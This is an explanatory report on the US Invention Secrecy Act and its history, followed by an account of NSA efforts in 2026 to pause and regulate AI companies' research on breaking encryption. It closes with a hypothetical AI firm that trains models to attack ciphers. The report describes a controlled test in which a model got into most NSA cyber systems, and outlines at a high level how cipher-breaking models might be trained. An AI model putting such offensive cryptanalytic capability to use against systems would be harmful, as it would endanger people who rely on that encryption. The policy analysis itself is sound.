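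In April 2012 the patent office asked for comments on whether it should also withhold patents that would harm the country's economic security (FAS keeps the request in its collection). This would have made the program much larger, since almost any valuable technology matters to the economy. The Act still refers only to national security.

The inventions that agencies release from secrecy tend to be unexciting. *Congratulations, Your Genius Patent is Now a Military Secret* (Brustein, 2016) quotes Steven Aftergood, who tracked them for FAS, as saying that "the secrecy is more sexy than the invention in many cases." His sample leaves out everything that agencies still consider too sensitive to release. Many released inventions also go unpatented. Agencies dropped 77 orders in fiscal 2018, and the patent office told FAS that it had no record of a patent on any of the inventions involved.

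Brustein also describes an inventor named Geer, who applied in 2000 for a patent on a way to track stealth aircraft. The air force agreed to lift its order, and he received the patent in 2011, but he had lost a decade in which he could have marketed the idea. When he applied for a patent on a drone tracker in 2016, he left out the word "stealth", hoping the air force would not notice.

### The order on Fiat and Shamir's identification scheme

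In 1987 the patent office imposed a secrecy order on another piece of academic cryptography. Two researchers at the Weizmann Institute in Israel, Amos Fiat and RSA co-inventor Adi Shamir, had devised a way for people to prove their identity without revealing the secret that proves it.

A small example shows the idea. Dana's secret number is 8. Her bank uses the number 55, so she squares 8, divides by 55 and publishes the remainder, 9. To identify herself at a cash machine:

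1. Dana picks a random number, 12, squares it, divides by 55 and sends the remainder, 34.
2. The machine picks one of two requests at random. It asks either for her random number or for that number multiplied by her secret.
3. If the machine asks for the random number, Dana sends 12, and the machine checks that 12 squared leaves 34. If it asks for the product, she multiplies 12 by 8 and sends the remainder, 41. The machine squares 41, which leaves 31, and checks that 34 times 9 also leaves 31.

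An impostor can prepare for either request but not for both, so he fails half the time. His chance of passing 20 rounds is about one in a million. The exchange never reveals the 8 to the machine, and with realistically large numbers nobody knows a practical way to work it out from the published remainder.

According to Bruce Schneier's *Applied Cryptography*, Shamir and Fiat applied for an American patent on 9 July 1986, and the patent office imposed a secrecy order at the army's request on 6 January 1987, three days before the application was six months old. The 1978 orders had come at the same point in the process.

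The order required the inventors to warn every American who knew of the scheme and to report every foreigner who did. They had spent the second half of 1986 presenting it at conferences in Israel, Europe and the United States, so obeying would have meant reporting much of their own profession. They were not American citizens and had done the work abroad, so even a perfectly enforced order could not have kept the scheme from foreign governments.

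Academics and journalists soon heard about the order, and the patent office withdrew it within two days. Shamir and others believed that the NSA had quietly arranged this, although the agency would not comment. If they were right, the NSA, unlike the army, had learned from the events of 1978 that a secrecy order on published work brings bad publicity and protects nothing.

The order may also have been unlawful. Locke (2019), in *The Invention Secrecy Act*, writes that the Act applies only to inventions made in the United States. That is clearly true of the foreign-filing license, but the section on secrecy orders doesn't contain that limit. FAS's tables list 40 orders of "foreign origin" from 2015 to 2024, presumably on inventions that allied governments wanted to keep secret.

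### Claims for compensation

An inventor who claims compensation has to prove a loss, and the secrecy order makes evidence of that loss hard to collect. She cannot show the invention to customers or investors, so she may have no offers to present in court.

Courts have made it hard for inventors to recover losses caused by secrecy orders. In *Constant v. United States* (1980), the Court of Claims agreed that lost financing, lost licenses and canceled demonstrations could justify a claim. But the inventor recovered nothing after the trial because his evidence was too speculative, according to Sierra IP Law's *Invention Secrecy Act of 1951*. In *Hornback v. United States* (1993), an appeals court ruled that inventors can claim losses from secrecy only under the Invention Secrecy Act, not by suing under the Fifth Amendment for the taking of their property. In *Linick v. United States* (2012),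 the Court of Federal Claims held that an order does not by itself entitle an inventor to damages.

Even a very successful invention may not bring compensation for secrecy. In October 1985, Richard Cohen applied for a patent on night-vision goggles that a pilot could use with a full-color display, and he assigned it to Allied Corporation, a predecessor of Honeywell. The patent office issued a secrecy order in April 1986 and withheld the patent for 14 years, according to Courthouse News' *Inventor Of Secret Goggles Can't Sue Government*. In *Honeywell International Inc. v. United States*, Judge Susan Braden was the first to decide who has standing, or a sufficient legal stake, to sue for compensation under the Act, and she ruled against Cohen. The Court of Federal Claims' *Honeywell International, et al v. USA* (2014) records a $75 million settlement, but apparently for the government's use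 of the patented goggles, not for the years of secrecy.

Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic, a couple from Michigan, did better than most. They applied in July 2007 for a patent on a way to protect aircraft from heat-seeking missiles. In January 2009 the patent office imposed a secrecy order at the air force's request, and it issued a second one in November 2013. By then the air force had refused their claim for compensation. They sued in May 2014, arguing that the orders had ruined their business opportunities and kept them from getting foreign patents.

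In *Damnjanovic et al v. United States Department of the Air Force*, Judge Linda Parker (2015) let the claim for compensation proceed because she found the plaintiffs' account of lost sales, which they did not yet have to prove, plausible enough. She dismissed everything else, including a request that she order the agencies to write rules for handling claims. She rejected that request because the Act says only that they "may" write such rules. In December 2015 the government settled for $63,000.

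Parker also described the Act in terms that favor the government. She wrote that the patent office may impose secrecy if disclosure "might" be detrimental, and she quoted *Linick* for the same standard. For a private invention, the Act sets a stricter test, that disclosure "would be" detrimental. The difference did not affect her decision, but it suggests that judges may overlook the one extra protection Congress gave private inventors.

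### Why no court has ruled on free speech

Nestor searched two legal databases and found only two cases in which an inventor claimed that a secrecy order violated the First Amendment. In one, *Clark v. United States* (2014), the inventor, who had no lawyer, never identified an order against him. The other was the Damnjanovics' case. More cases may be under seal.

The Damnjanovics argued that the Act had stopped them from talking about their invention, even to potential customers, and asked Parker to declare the Act unconstitutional. But the orders had ended by the time she ruled, and a court can make such a declaration only for someone who faces a present harm or a significant chance of a future one. The couple replied that they were challenging the Act, which was still in force, and not just the expired orders. They had obeyed the orders until the government lifted them, and Parker held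 that because their injury was in the past, they could no longer challenge the Act.

Suing before an order arrives is not much easier, because the inventor has to show that one is imminent without knowing what the reviewers are looking for. A man named Farag asked for an order on his process for enriching uranium. The Defense and Energy Departments refused, and he sued in 2007 to make them impose one. He later asked for $500 million, which he thought the government would have owed him if it had imposed the order. The court dismissed the case because the danger of nuclear annihilation from someone reading his application was "too remote and generalized" to give him standing. The judge was deciding whether Farag could sue, not whether an agency could reasonably fear publication, so Nestor reads too much into the remark in thinking it casts doubt on secrecy orders in general.

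An inventor whose order is still in force has the best chance in court. She has a present injury, the government plainly caused it, and a judge could end it by lifting the order. But she has to argue her case without revealing the invention. In *Halpern v. United States* (1958), an appeals court allowed a closed trial over a secret invention if it could be held without serious risk to military secrets. The government can still invoke the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence and can end a lawsuit if the subject itself is a state secret.

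The agency can also make the constitutional claim moot by dropping the order. Agencies dropped the orders on Davida, Nicolai and Shamir within days or months, and did the same in all three appeals that had reached the Secretary of Commerce by 1980. They may not have been trying to avoid a ruling, since most of those orders were hard to defend anyway. Courts sometimes decide a moot case when disputes of its kind always end too soon for a judgment, but the inventor would normally have to show that she is likely to receive another order.

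The question could also come up in a criminal trial if prosecutors charged someone with breaking an order. As of 1980, the Justice Department had never brought such a charge.

If a court did rule on a challenge to a secrecy order, the result would probably depend on the invention. Nestor expects the Act as a whole to survive, because some inventions are dangerous enough to justify a prior restraint, but thinks a particular inventor could have a strong claim. The Supreme Court let newspapers publish the Pentagon Papers, which the government had written and classified, so it would be odd to give an official more power than that over an idea a private citizen thought of herself.

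### The case for the system and the case against it

The numbers are the best argument for the system. Agencies place about 15 John Doe orders a year on average, and FAS (2016) noted that most orders in force apply to inventions developed with government support. The government often has other ways to keep those inventions secret. Locke explains that under the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, anyone who invents something with federal money must report it to the funding agency before applying for a patent. More than half of the new orders from 2020 to 2024 were the mildest type, which mainly restates export rules. Brustein found no clear evidence that the Invention Secrecy Act holds back technology.

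There is little evidence either way, however, because the inventions are secret. Daniel Gross found that secrecy orders in the Second World War had lasting effects on firms, but those orders covered a far larger share of applications than later ones.

Critics object more to the lack of outside control than to the number of orders. Aftergood (2010) argued that a closed process without external review can harm the security it is meant to protect. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) called John Doe orders the "most vexing" kind. When the number of new orders rose by 66 percent in fiscal 2011, FAS pointed out that the statistics do not show whether the orders were justified and that Congress had not investigated the program for years. These complaints are fair even if the number of orders is low, because an unjustified order harms the inventor who receives it no matter how few others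 receive one.

Nestor makes a different criticism, that the Act no longer works well. Since 2013 American patent law has been more generous to inventors who disclose an invention up to a year before they apply, including those who use or sell it abroad. Disclosing early can help an inventor, because it keeps a rival's later publication from defeating her patent. By the time the patent office sees the application, foreign governments may already have seen the invention. But this gap is older than the 2013 change, since Stanford and MIT both published their public-key methods before they applied for patents in 1977. Most companies still keep quiet until they file, because many other countries refuse to patent anything already public.

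### Proposed reforms

Most of the House committee's 1980 proposals would still address the main complaints. Patent lawyers have since suggested removing the 75 percent limit on partial payments, dropping the requirement to prove actual damages, and giving agencies two years to answer a compensation claim.

Nestor wants the government to publish a usable list of sensitive subjects, so that inventors know when they risk a secrecy order. In return, inventors working on those subjects would lose the right to a patent if they disclosed their work before applying. Nestor admits that this penalty would be unfair without the list. Even with the list, the rule might backfire, because an inventor who had already published would have no reason to apply, and the patent office would never see the invention.

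The proposals on court review are more promising. One would give judges better procedures for hearing a case while the invention is still secret. The other would let an inventor bring a free-speech claim even after the order ended, which would have allowed the Damnjanovics to get a ruling. It would not make up for the years in which inventors could not speak, but an agency could no longer avoid a ruling by lifting the order.

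## The NSA and AI companies' cryptography research, 2026

By the end of November 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, had paused research on breaking encryption because the NSA asked them to, according to press reports. Reuters and Axios described this as a request, not a legal order, but the companies had seen that summer that the government could keep a new model off the market.

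### The executive order and the export restrictions

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws in computer systems. The company gave selected researchers and organizations early access through a program called Project Glasswing. Defense One (2026) reported in June that the program had grown to about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries. The NSA's red teams, which attack computer systems to test them, had used Mythos through the same program but had lost access by then. In August Defense One (2026) reported that the NSA was using versions of Mythos under special arrangements with Anthropic. Meanwhile, the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, was fighting the company in court. The department had labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk because the company would not relax its limits on some military uses.

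President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The order gave the NSA a part in testing AI models before release, but it disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Ten days later the Commerce Department put export controls on Mythos and on Fable, another Anthropic model. The public lost access to both, even inside the United States, presumably because a model that anyone can use over the internet is also available to foreigners.

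Senator Mark Warner, the vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the NSA's director, General Joshua Rudd, had reported that Mythos 5 got into almost all of the agency's cyber systems within several hours during a test. The test had alarmed officials. According to defence-industry.eu's *U.S. limits access to advanced Anthropic AI models*, it was a controlled test, and the Commerce Department imposed its restrictions in response to the growing risk.

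Two weeks after the restrictions, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone. The administration approved a broad release by 8 July. In early August it reportedly finished a "voluntary framework" for the most capable models, but did not publish it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) said in October that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered, who had access to the text, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

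In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the framework is voluntary in name only, because companies that had watched the government act against Anthropic would hesitate to refuse a request. He adds that Congress had not explicitly authorized any of this. The sequence of events supports his point about pressure but doesn't show that the export controls were a punishment, and Conner concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. He wants Congress to give the executive branch a temporary power to restrict AI models, with mandatory disclosure and review by the courts.

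### What the companies told the government

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that AI companies had been talking privately with officials about cryptography since the summer, while the framework was still being worked on. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation that they were progressing much faster than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken encryption, but they believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. This frightened the NSA, and the administration asked the companies to pause.

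Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026) that each company's researchers, while testing unreleased models, had independently discovered weaknesses in certain cryptographic methods on which internet security relies. These flaws come from the mathematics of the methods themselves, so they are as old as the methods. The companies did not name the affected systems, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

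They did say that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), formerly the National Bureau of Standards, issued those standards for newer encryption methods designed to resist quantum computers, which could one day solve some of the problems that today's public-key methods depend on. The newer methods use different mathematics from the systems in which the companies found weaknesses.

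Encryption can have a serious weakness even if no one can yet use it to read a message. The companies have not published any figures, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the best known attack on a cipher takes 2 to the 128th power steps. A machine that performs a trillion steps a second would need about 11 billion billion years. If a researcher cuts the attack to 2 to the 100th power steps, it becomes 268 million times faster, but the same machine still needs 40 billion years. A second improvement of the same size would cut the time to about 150 years, and a thousand such machines could then finish in less than two months. A company could therefore truthfully describe a discovery as no immediate threat while believing that more research and enough computing power might turn it into a working attack.

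### The pauses

The public learned of the pauses in stages. On 30 November the news site The Information reported that OpenAI had recently held back from possible breakthroughs in cryptography. The *New York Times* reported on 3 December that the NSA was behind the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic. Reuters added Google on 6 December, in a story that appeared as Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). As a result, the order in which the press revealed the pauses differs from the order in which they began:

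| Company | Start of the pause, according to Reuters | First press report |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | October | 3 December |
| Google | November | 6 December |
| OpenAI | No date given | 30 November |

The evidence for these dates is thin. Reuters relied on two anonymous sources, and only one gave the October date for Anthropic. Both said that all three companies had paused, but VandeHei wrote that it was unclear whether all of them had. Anthropic and Google did not respond to Reuters, and OpenAI referred Reuters to the joint statement, which does not mention a pause.

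It is also unclear how much work stopped. On 30 November, more than a month after it reportedly began holding back, Anthropic announced that unreleased AI models had found a theoretical attack on two of the post-quantum standards. It said the attack did not break them in practice, and independent cryptographers agreed. But *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reported that the company was now "somewhat less confident" in the standards' mathematics over the long run. Anthropic may have finished this research before October, or the pause may have covered only attacks on encryption already in wide use.

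### The warnings of December

On 2 December the NSA advised the operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces part of the announcement, which said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of "some cryptographic systems currently in use." The NSA also warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. Even a weakness that nobody can exploit yet therefore matters for messages that must stay secret for years.

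The same day, the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the White House's cyber office said in another statement that the advances did "not present an immediate and widespread threat." Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, OpenAI and Cloudflare, urged organizations to adopt post-quantum encryption as soon as possible. Matthew Prince, who runs Cloudflare, wrote that his company had been briefed on the problem but could not yet give all the details. British officials confirmed that there was an undisclosed discovery. The secret had evidently spread beyond the NSA and the companies that found the weaknesses, although it is not clear how much each group knew.

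These announcements were hard to interpret. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week in which even security experts struggled to judge the danger. Rumors circulated that AI was close to solving P versus NP, a mathematical problem with large implications for encryption. The price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply. Anthropic's published attack on the post-quantum standards added to the confusion because it came two days before the NSA's warning. Otto connected the two, but the companies later said that the weaknesses they had reported to the government were unrelated to those papers.

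The joint statement of 5 December was partly meant to calm people. The companies said they had reported the weaknesses promptly and consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. The White House promoted their statement along with one from Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who also leads the administration's task force on advanced AI. Clayton wrote that it was critical for the companies to act responsibly, as they had promised in an agreement he called the White House Accord. An unnamed official told Axios that people did not need to hoard food.

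The companies' plans suggest more concern than that. Anthropic and OpenAI said they would move their systems to post-quantum encryption by the first half of 2027, with critical systems earlier, which is several years sooner than they had previously expected. An executive order earlier in the year had moved the federal government's deadline from 2035 to 2030.

### The rules under consideration

The NSA may want more than a pause. According to Reuters, it has shared proposed rules with AI companies that include three main restrictions:

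- People in the AI industry would need a US government security clearance to do sensitive cryptography research.
- Companies would have to limit how far their customers can use AI models to look for weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms.
- The NSA would get a first look at any significant findings in AI-backed codebreaking.

The clearance rule would be the most unusual. Companies often need cleared staff for sensitive government contracts, but the government has rarely used clearances to restrict theoretical science. Under such a rule, a mathematician at Google might need the government's permission to work on a problem Google came up with, using Google's computers and money. Reuters called it potentially the strictest American limit on cryptographic technology since the 1990s, when officials tried to control exports of encryption software.

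The companies already do some of what the second rule would require. Anthropic and OpenAI said on 5 December that they were strengthening safeguards to keep their commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. A professor who uses a commercial model to study such attacks could lose a research tool even if the government never contacted her. Democracy Now!'s *NSA Push to Nationalize AI Encryption Research Is Dangerous Threat* (2026) warns that academics would lose access to AI tools for encryption research, leaving the work to the NSA and researchers it approves. The program describes this as part of an NSA directive, while Reuters reported only that rules were still under consideration.

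The effect of the first-look rule would depend on whether a company could publish over the NSA's objection. In the voluntary review of the 1980s, the NSA also saw papers before publication, but authors could ignore its advice. The press accounts do not indicate whether AI companies would have the same freedom, or how long the NSA's review could take.

Reuters could not establish whether the proposals would become formal requirements, which agency would enforce them, or how widely they would apply. Constantin (2026), in *NSA AI cryptography curbs*, lists the same gaps. Reuters also noted that the Commerce Department, not the NSA, has traditionally controlled the spread of American cryptography. A clearance rule that applied only to the three companies would be easier to enforce, but it would not cover anyone else with a capable model, such as a graduate student who downloads a free one.

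The legal basis for the rules is also unknown, and the NSA has so far not publicly claimed any legal power to impose them. Executive Order 14409 is unlikely to authorize compulsory rules, given what it says about licensing, although that passage concerns AI models and not the discoveries people make with them. A year earlier, *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) considered a similar question, how the government could lawfully constrain dangerous AI. It concluded that classifying AI research would be "a classic prior restraint" and that the authority for such controls must come from Congress. It also described the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent for such a system.

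### The NSA's reply

The agency answered the reports on 8 December in a statement to Axios, which Lotz (2026) quotes in *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*. It said it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports," but working with the companies to defend them against foreign intelligence services that were "actively targeting their models, research, and people," while advancing research that improved national security. It said this collaboration would let American companies develop their technology "at full speed with confidence."

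The published passages of the NSA's reply do not mention cryptography, the pauses or the proposed rules. The agency could have asked three companies to stop one line of research and still believe that it was not slowing technology in general. In The Straits Times' *NSA backs AI firms in cryptography research row* (2026), Reuters presented the statement alongside its own earlier report and asked the agency for further comment, but did not immediately get an answer.

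VandeHei describes a broader role for the NSA. He reports that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them down, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime" but approves of it, and calls the handling of the encryption problem "smart, proactive thinking." He argues that no other federal agency has the staff and skills to test the best models and deal with an unexpected encryption crisis. His claim about rejected models is hard to check because he doesn't name the models or identify his sources.

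### The argument over the pause

Supporters of the pause worry mainly about theft. Some intelligence officials feared that China could steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption, according to VandeHei, who notes that the companies are responsible for their own security. Stopping further research prevents the theft of attacks that have not yet been developed, but it does not protect information about the weaknesses the companies had already found. The useful measures for protecting those findings are the ones Anthropic and OpenAI announced, which are to restrict access to the findings and tighten security around their most capable models.

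Altman accepted the government's authority. On a podcast broadcast on 6 December, he called research into codebreaking a "huge national security issue" and said the government had correctly decided that decisions like "who sees what when" were its own to make. He may well believe this, but his company also had to delay a product in June because the government asked. He described encryption as "a little bit of special case" because the government has a strong interest in it. This limited concession does not imply that officials should decide who may see other kinds of AI research.

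The joint statement, which OpenAI had issued a day earlier, was less deferential. In it, the companies defended testing models' cryptographic abilities as a way to learn what the models can do before release and to give defenders time to act. They wrote that cryptographers come to trust a system because it survives repeated attempts to break it. They also cited Shafi Goldwasser, a winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, for the view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. A company can think a pause unwise and still let the government decide, so the statement is compatible with Altman's position. But it suggests that OpenAI had more doubts about the pause than he expressed.

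Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, thinks the NSA's effort is bound to fail because foreign AI companies can do the research that Americans cannot. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he told Reuters. Anthropic and OpenAI say they found weaknesses separately, which supports his view. If two groups with similar models can do so within months of each other, a third group with a slightly weaker model may soon do the same.

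One of Reuters' sources said that the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. By those figures, the pause could have used up almost two-thirds of the American lead in this field, provided that Chinese researchers were working on the same problems. That probably overstates the loss, because the American companies were still improving their models in general and might make up the lost time quickly once they resumed. The source was also reporting the frustration of researchers who wanted to get back to work.

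Soghoian's objection is stronger against a permanent monopoly than against a short delay. If secrecy held off an attack until banks and governments had replaced their encryption, it would have been useful even if foreigners discovered everything later. But a 90-day lead would be too short for that. Even Anthropic and OpenAI, which know what the weaknesses are, may need until the middle of 2027 to replace theirs, and federal agencies have until 2030. A pause also would not speed up the replacement. The NSA's public warning may have, since Google and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, brought forward their plans after it.

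Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, argues that limits on research would leave Americans more exposed. In *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (Castro, 2026), he defends open research combined with responsible disclosure, in which researchers tell the people who can fix a flaw before they tell everyone else. He points out that the best codebreakers used to work at the NSA's headquarters in Fort Meade, Maryland, but increasingly they are AI systems built in Silicon Valley. The government therefore depends on private research, such as the findings the companies reported to it in 2026, to learn about weaknesses in its own systems.

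Castro also gives historical reasons for not leaving cryptography to the government. In 1993, the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, an encryption device for which government agencies would have held spare keys. Matt Blaze, an outside computer scientist, found a serious vulnerability in it, and the administration eventually gave up the plan. Under a strict clearance rule, a researcher like Blaze might not have been allowed to examine the chip. In 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden revealed that the NSA had secretly tried to weaken cryptographic protections, including by influencing a NIST standard for generating keys. NIST later withdrew the algorithm.

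The second example raises the problem that the first-look rule might tempt the NSA to keep a newly reported weakness secret and use it against foreign codes. But the agency warned the public, and VandeHei reports that it did so sooner than even the companies expected. All three welcomed the warning. This is evidence that the NSA can put defense first, though it could hardly have counted on being the only one to exploit the weaknesses once several companies knew about them.

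Geller (2026) reports in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* that other experts and large technology companies also object to controls on research, which they expect to harm national security. Some of them have a commercial interest in avoiding new rules, but their argument is much the same as Castro's. Soghoian also criticized how officials informed the public. He told Democracy Now! that experts had long known the world's encryption was getting old, that the upgrade should not have been so rushed, and that the government owed people much clearer information.

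The proposed clearance rule would affect foreign researchers most. The frontier AI companies, which employ experts from around the world, would have to seek exemptions or limit important research to American staff. One of Reuters' sources said that classification could bar some non-American cryptographers from reading their own work. Officials could restrict access to the files, but the researchers would still remember their findings, and some might take jobs abroad where they could continue the research.

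## Whether these tools could make civilian AI research secret

The NSA got AI companies to pause their research without invoking any law. If a company refused, officials would have to rely on the tools from the 1970s cryptography dispute, and the power those tools gave them would depend on what the company had done with its discovery.

Suppose Calder, an AI company in San Francisco, finds a training method that makes models much better at breaking ciphers. Many ciphers, including Merkle's Khufu, repeat one mixing step, and each repetition is called a round. Calder starts by training a model on ciphers weakened to two or three rounds. A program checks every attack the model proposes, and Calder adds a round each time the model succeeds. Eleven of the forty employees who know the method are foreign citizens. The trained model has 500 billion weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that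 determine how a model behaves. At two bytes each, they take up one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive.

| What Calder does | Who has to keep quiet | For how long | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies for a patent and receives a secrecy order | The company, the inventors and anyone else who knows of the order | One year, with unlimited renewals | Two years in prison, a $10,000 fine and loss of the patent |
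| Publishes the method first | Nobody | Not applicable | None under the Invention Secrecy Act |
| Keeps the method as a trade secret | Staff and partners who owe the company confidentiality | As long as the company keeps it secret | Damages, and up to 10 years in prison for theft, or 15 if the thief meant to help a foreign government |
| Develops it under a classified contract | The company and its cleared staff | Usually 10 to 25 years, and often longer for cryptology | Ten years in prison, plus loss of clearances and contracts |
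| Agrees to a request to stop | Nobody by law, though staff must follow company policy | Until the company resumes | None by law |

### If Calder applies for a patent

The patent office would presumably send Calder's application to the NSA. If the NSA asked for a secrecy order, the forty employees could keep discussing the method with one another, but Calder would need permission to explain it to anyone else. Calder could petition for a general permit to cover routine conversations, but USPTO rules would ordinarily require it to show that the people involved held high enough security clearances.

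The eleven foreign employees would be harder to control. The U.S. Code's *Secrecy of Certain Inventions and Filing Applications in Foreign Country*, which contains the Act, punishes only people who disclose an invention "with knowledge of such order." But the patent office forbids the company to mention the order to a foreign national who has learned of the invention. A French engineer who was not a named inventor could describe the method to a friend without breaking the Act, because nobody had told him about the order. His confidentiality agreement with Calder would still bind him, and export rules might too.

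The order's effect on the weights is less clear. It would forbid disclosing the invention in any form, but releasing the weights may not disclose it. Someone who copied them would have a model that breaks ciphers, but nobody can reliably work out a training method from a model's weights. If Calder's application described only the method, the company could argue that the order left it free to release the weights. That argument would be much weaker if the application also described the trained model.

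The Act forbids disclosing an invention but allows its use, so Calder could keep training models with its method and breaking ciphers in its own offices. It might even sell access to the model, if the answers did not reveal the method. The pauses of 2026 reportedly stopped the research itself, so they went further than a secrecy order could. An order also would not bind a rival that found the same method and never applied for a patent. That could easily happen, since Anthropic and OpenAI found their weaknesses separately.

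Some applicants can get a secrecy order lifted by deleting the sensitive part of the application, if what remains is still enough for a skilled reader to make the invention. This would be of little use to Calder, because the sensitive part is the method itself.

### If it publishes first

If Calder posts a paper before it applies for a patent, the patent office has no application to put under a secrecy order. Calder can still apply within a year of posting. If the office then issued an order, Calder could petition to have it lifted, using the paper as evidence that secrecy would be futile.

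Officials who learned of the paper beforehand could ask a judge to block its publication, as they did with *The Progressive*. But that case rested on the Atomic Energy Act, and no similar statute covers codebreaking methods that a company develops with its own money. Export rules normally exempt published research, so a company that expects restrictions has a reason to publish early, which is what the NSA would least want. Calder's main reason not to publish would be commercial, since its competitors could read the paper too.

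Publishing the weights would carry more legal risk. In June 2026, the Commerce Department put export controls on two Anthropic models, showing that it is willing to treat a model as a controlled product. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main law behind the department's controls, a willful violation can bring 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. These penalties are far heavier than those for breaking a secrecy order.

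### If it keeps a trade secret

Calder would most likely keep its training method as a trade secret rather than apply for a patent. A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Unlike a patent, it requires no publication and has no fixed expiry date. It suits a training method well because customers can use the finished model without seeing how the company made it.

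The most capable AI companies differ greatly in how often they seek patents. IPWatchdog's *Global AI Patent Grants Top 100,000 for First Time* (2026) reports these counts of AI patent applications in 2025 from IFI Claims, a patent data company:

| Company | US applications | Applications worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 682 | 2,162 |
| Google | 671 | 1,672 |
| OpenAI | 27 | 35 |
| Anthropic | 7 | 8 |
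| xAI | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0 |

Lily Iacurci of IFI Claims attributes part of the difference to companies that prefer trade secrets. WIPO's *Accelerating GenAI patenting activity*, a survey by the United Nations' patent agency, reaches the same conclusion about OpenAI. It counts 35 filings in the company's entire portfolio in late 2025. IFI Claims gives the same number for that year alone, so one of the two descriptions may be wrong, but the number is very small either way. OpenAI's patents cover product features such as image generation and text editing, not the basic design of its models. The company seems not to patent methods like Calder's.

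OpenAI and Anthropic together filed 34 US applications in 2025. If agencies sealed them at the general rate for 2024, about one in 1,300, the pair would receive one secrecy order every 38 years. Reviewers would surely take more interest in codebreaking than in an average invention, but they can seal only what a company sends in. Google files enough that the same rate would produce an order about every two years. (Applications under secrecy orders don't appear in these counts, since the patent office does not publish them.)

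The Invention Secrecy Act therefore does not cover most of what these companies know. It gives the NSA no right to inspect Calder's files, so the agency might never learn that the method exists. The "first look" rule that the NSA reportedly proposed in 2026 would fill this gap.

Trade secrecy gives the government part of what it wants, because Calder has its own reasons to keep the method from rivals and foreign spies. But the company may later decide to publish the method to attract researchers, or license it to a partner, subject to export rules. Its staff can also leave. California generally does not enforce agreements that stop people from working for a competitor, so any of the forty could join a rival. They would still have to keep the method confidential, but it is hard to prove that an engineer used a remembered idea.

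### If it works under a classified contract

The government would have the most control if the NSA paid Calder to develop the method. The work would then be "produced by or for" the government and so eligible for classification under the ordinary rules. Officials could classify the method and the weights from the start and require Calder to keep both on approved computers. The eleven foreign employees would almost certainly have to leave the project, since the government rarely gives foreigners access to classified work.

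A contract requires Calder's consent and covers only the work done under it. If Calder had invented the method with its own money and then improved it for the NSA, the two sides could disagree about which parts the government controlled. Patent rules account for such disputes by requiring a company that asks the office to lift a secrecy order to identify any government contract under which it developed the invention, or to which the invention is otherwise related.

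### If officials simply ask

If officials ask Calder to stop and it agrees, nobody has a legal duty to keep the method secret or faces a legal penalty for disclosing it. Calder's managers can restart the work whenever they like. Its researchers have less choice. Xerox refused to let Merkle publish his paper in 1989, and a Calder employee who ignored the company's decision could lose her job.

A request also lacks the modest protections of a secrecy order, which must be renewed each year, can be appealed and allows a claim for compensation. If Calder employed 50 cryptography researchers at $1 million each a year, a two-month pause would waste about $8 million of their time, and the company could claim none of it under the Act.

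Calder might still agree, even if no official makes an explicit threat, because officials can penalize a refusal in other ways. They can restrict exports of its next model, delay approval of a release, or give a contract to someone else.

### Whether a declared emergency would change the answer

The Invention Secrecy Act suspends its one-year limit on secrecy orders during a national emergency, and Truman's emergency kept the limit suspended for the Act's first 27 years. A modern emergency probably does not suspend the limit unless the president invokes the Act's emergency provision. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 (U.S. Code, *National Emergencies*, 2018) bars officials from using a statutory emergency power until the president specifies the provision that authorizes it, either in the emergency declaration or in a published executive order. Congress exempted a few provisions from these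 rules, mostly on government contracts, but not the Invention Secrecy Act.

A government lawyer could answer that the clause on secrecy orders applies automatically, without anyone having to invoke it, because it says that an order in effect during an emergency "shall remain in effect" until six months after the emergency ends. This is a fair reading of the words. But President Carter declared an emergency over the American hostages in Iran in November 1979, eight months after agencies had finished reviewing their old orders, and his successors kept renewing it for decades. If the clause worked automatically, the yearly limit on secrecy orders would have been suspended for most of the time since then, and agencies would not have needed to renew the orders each year.

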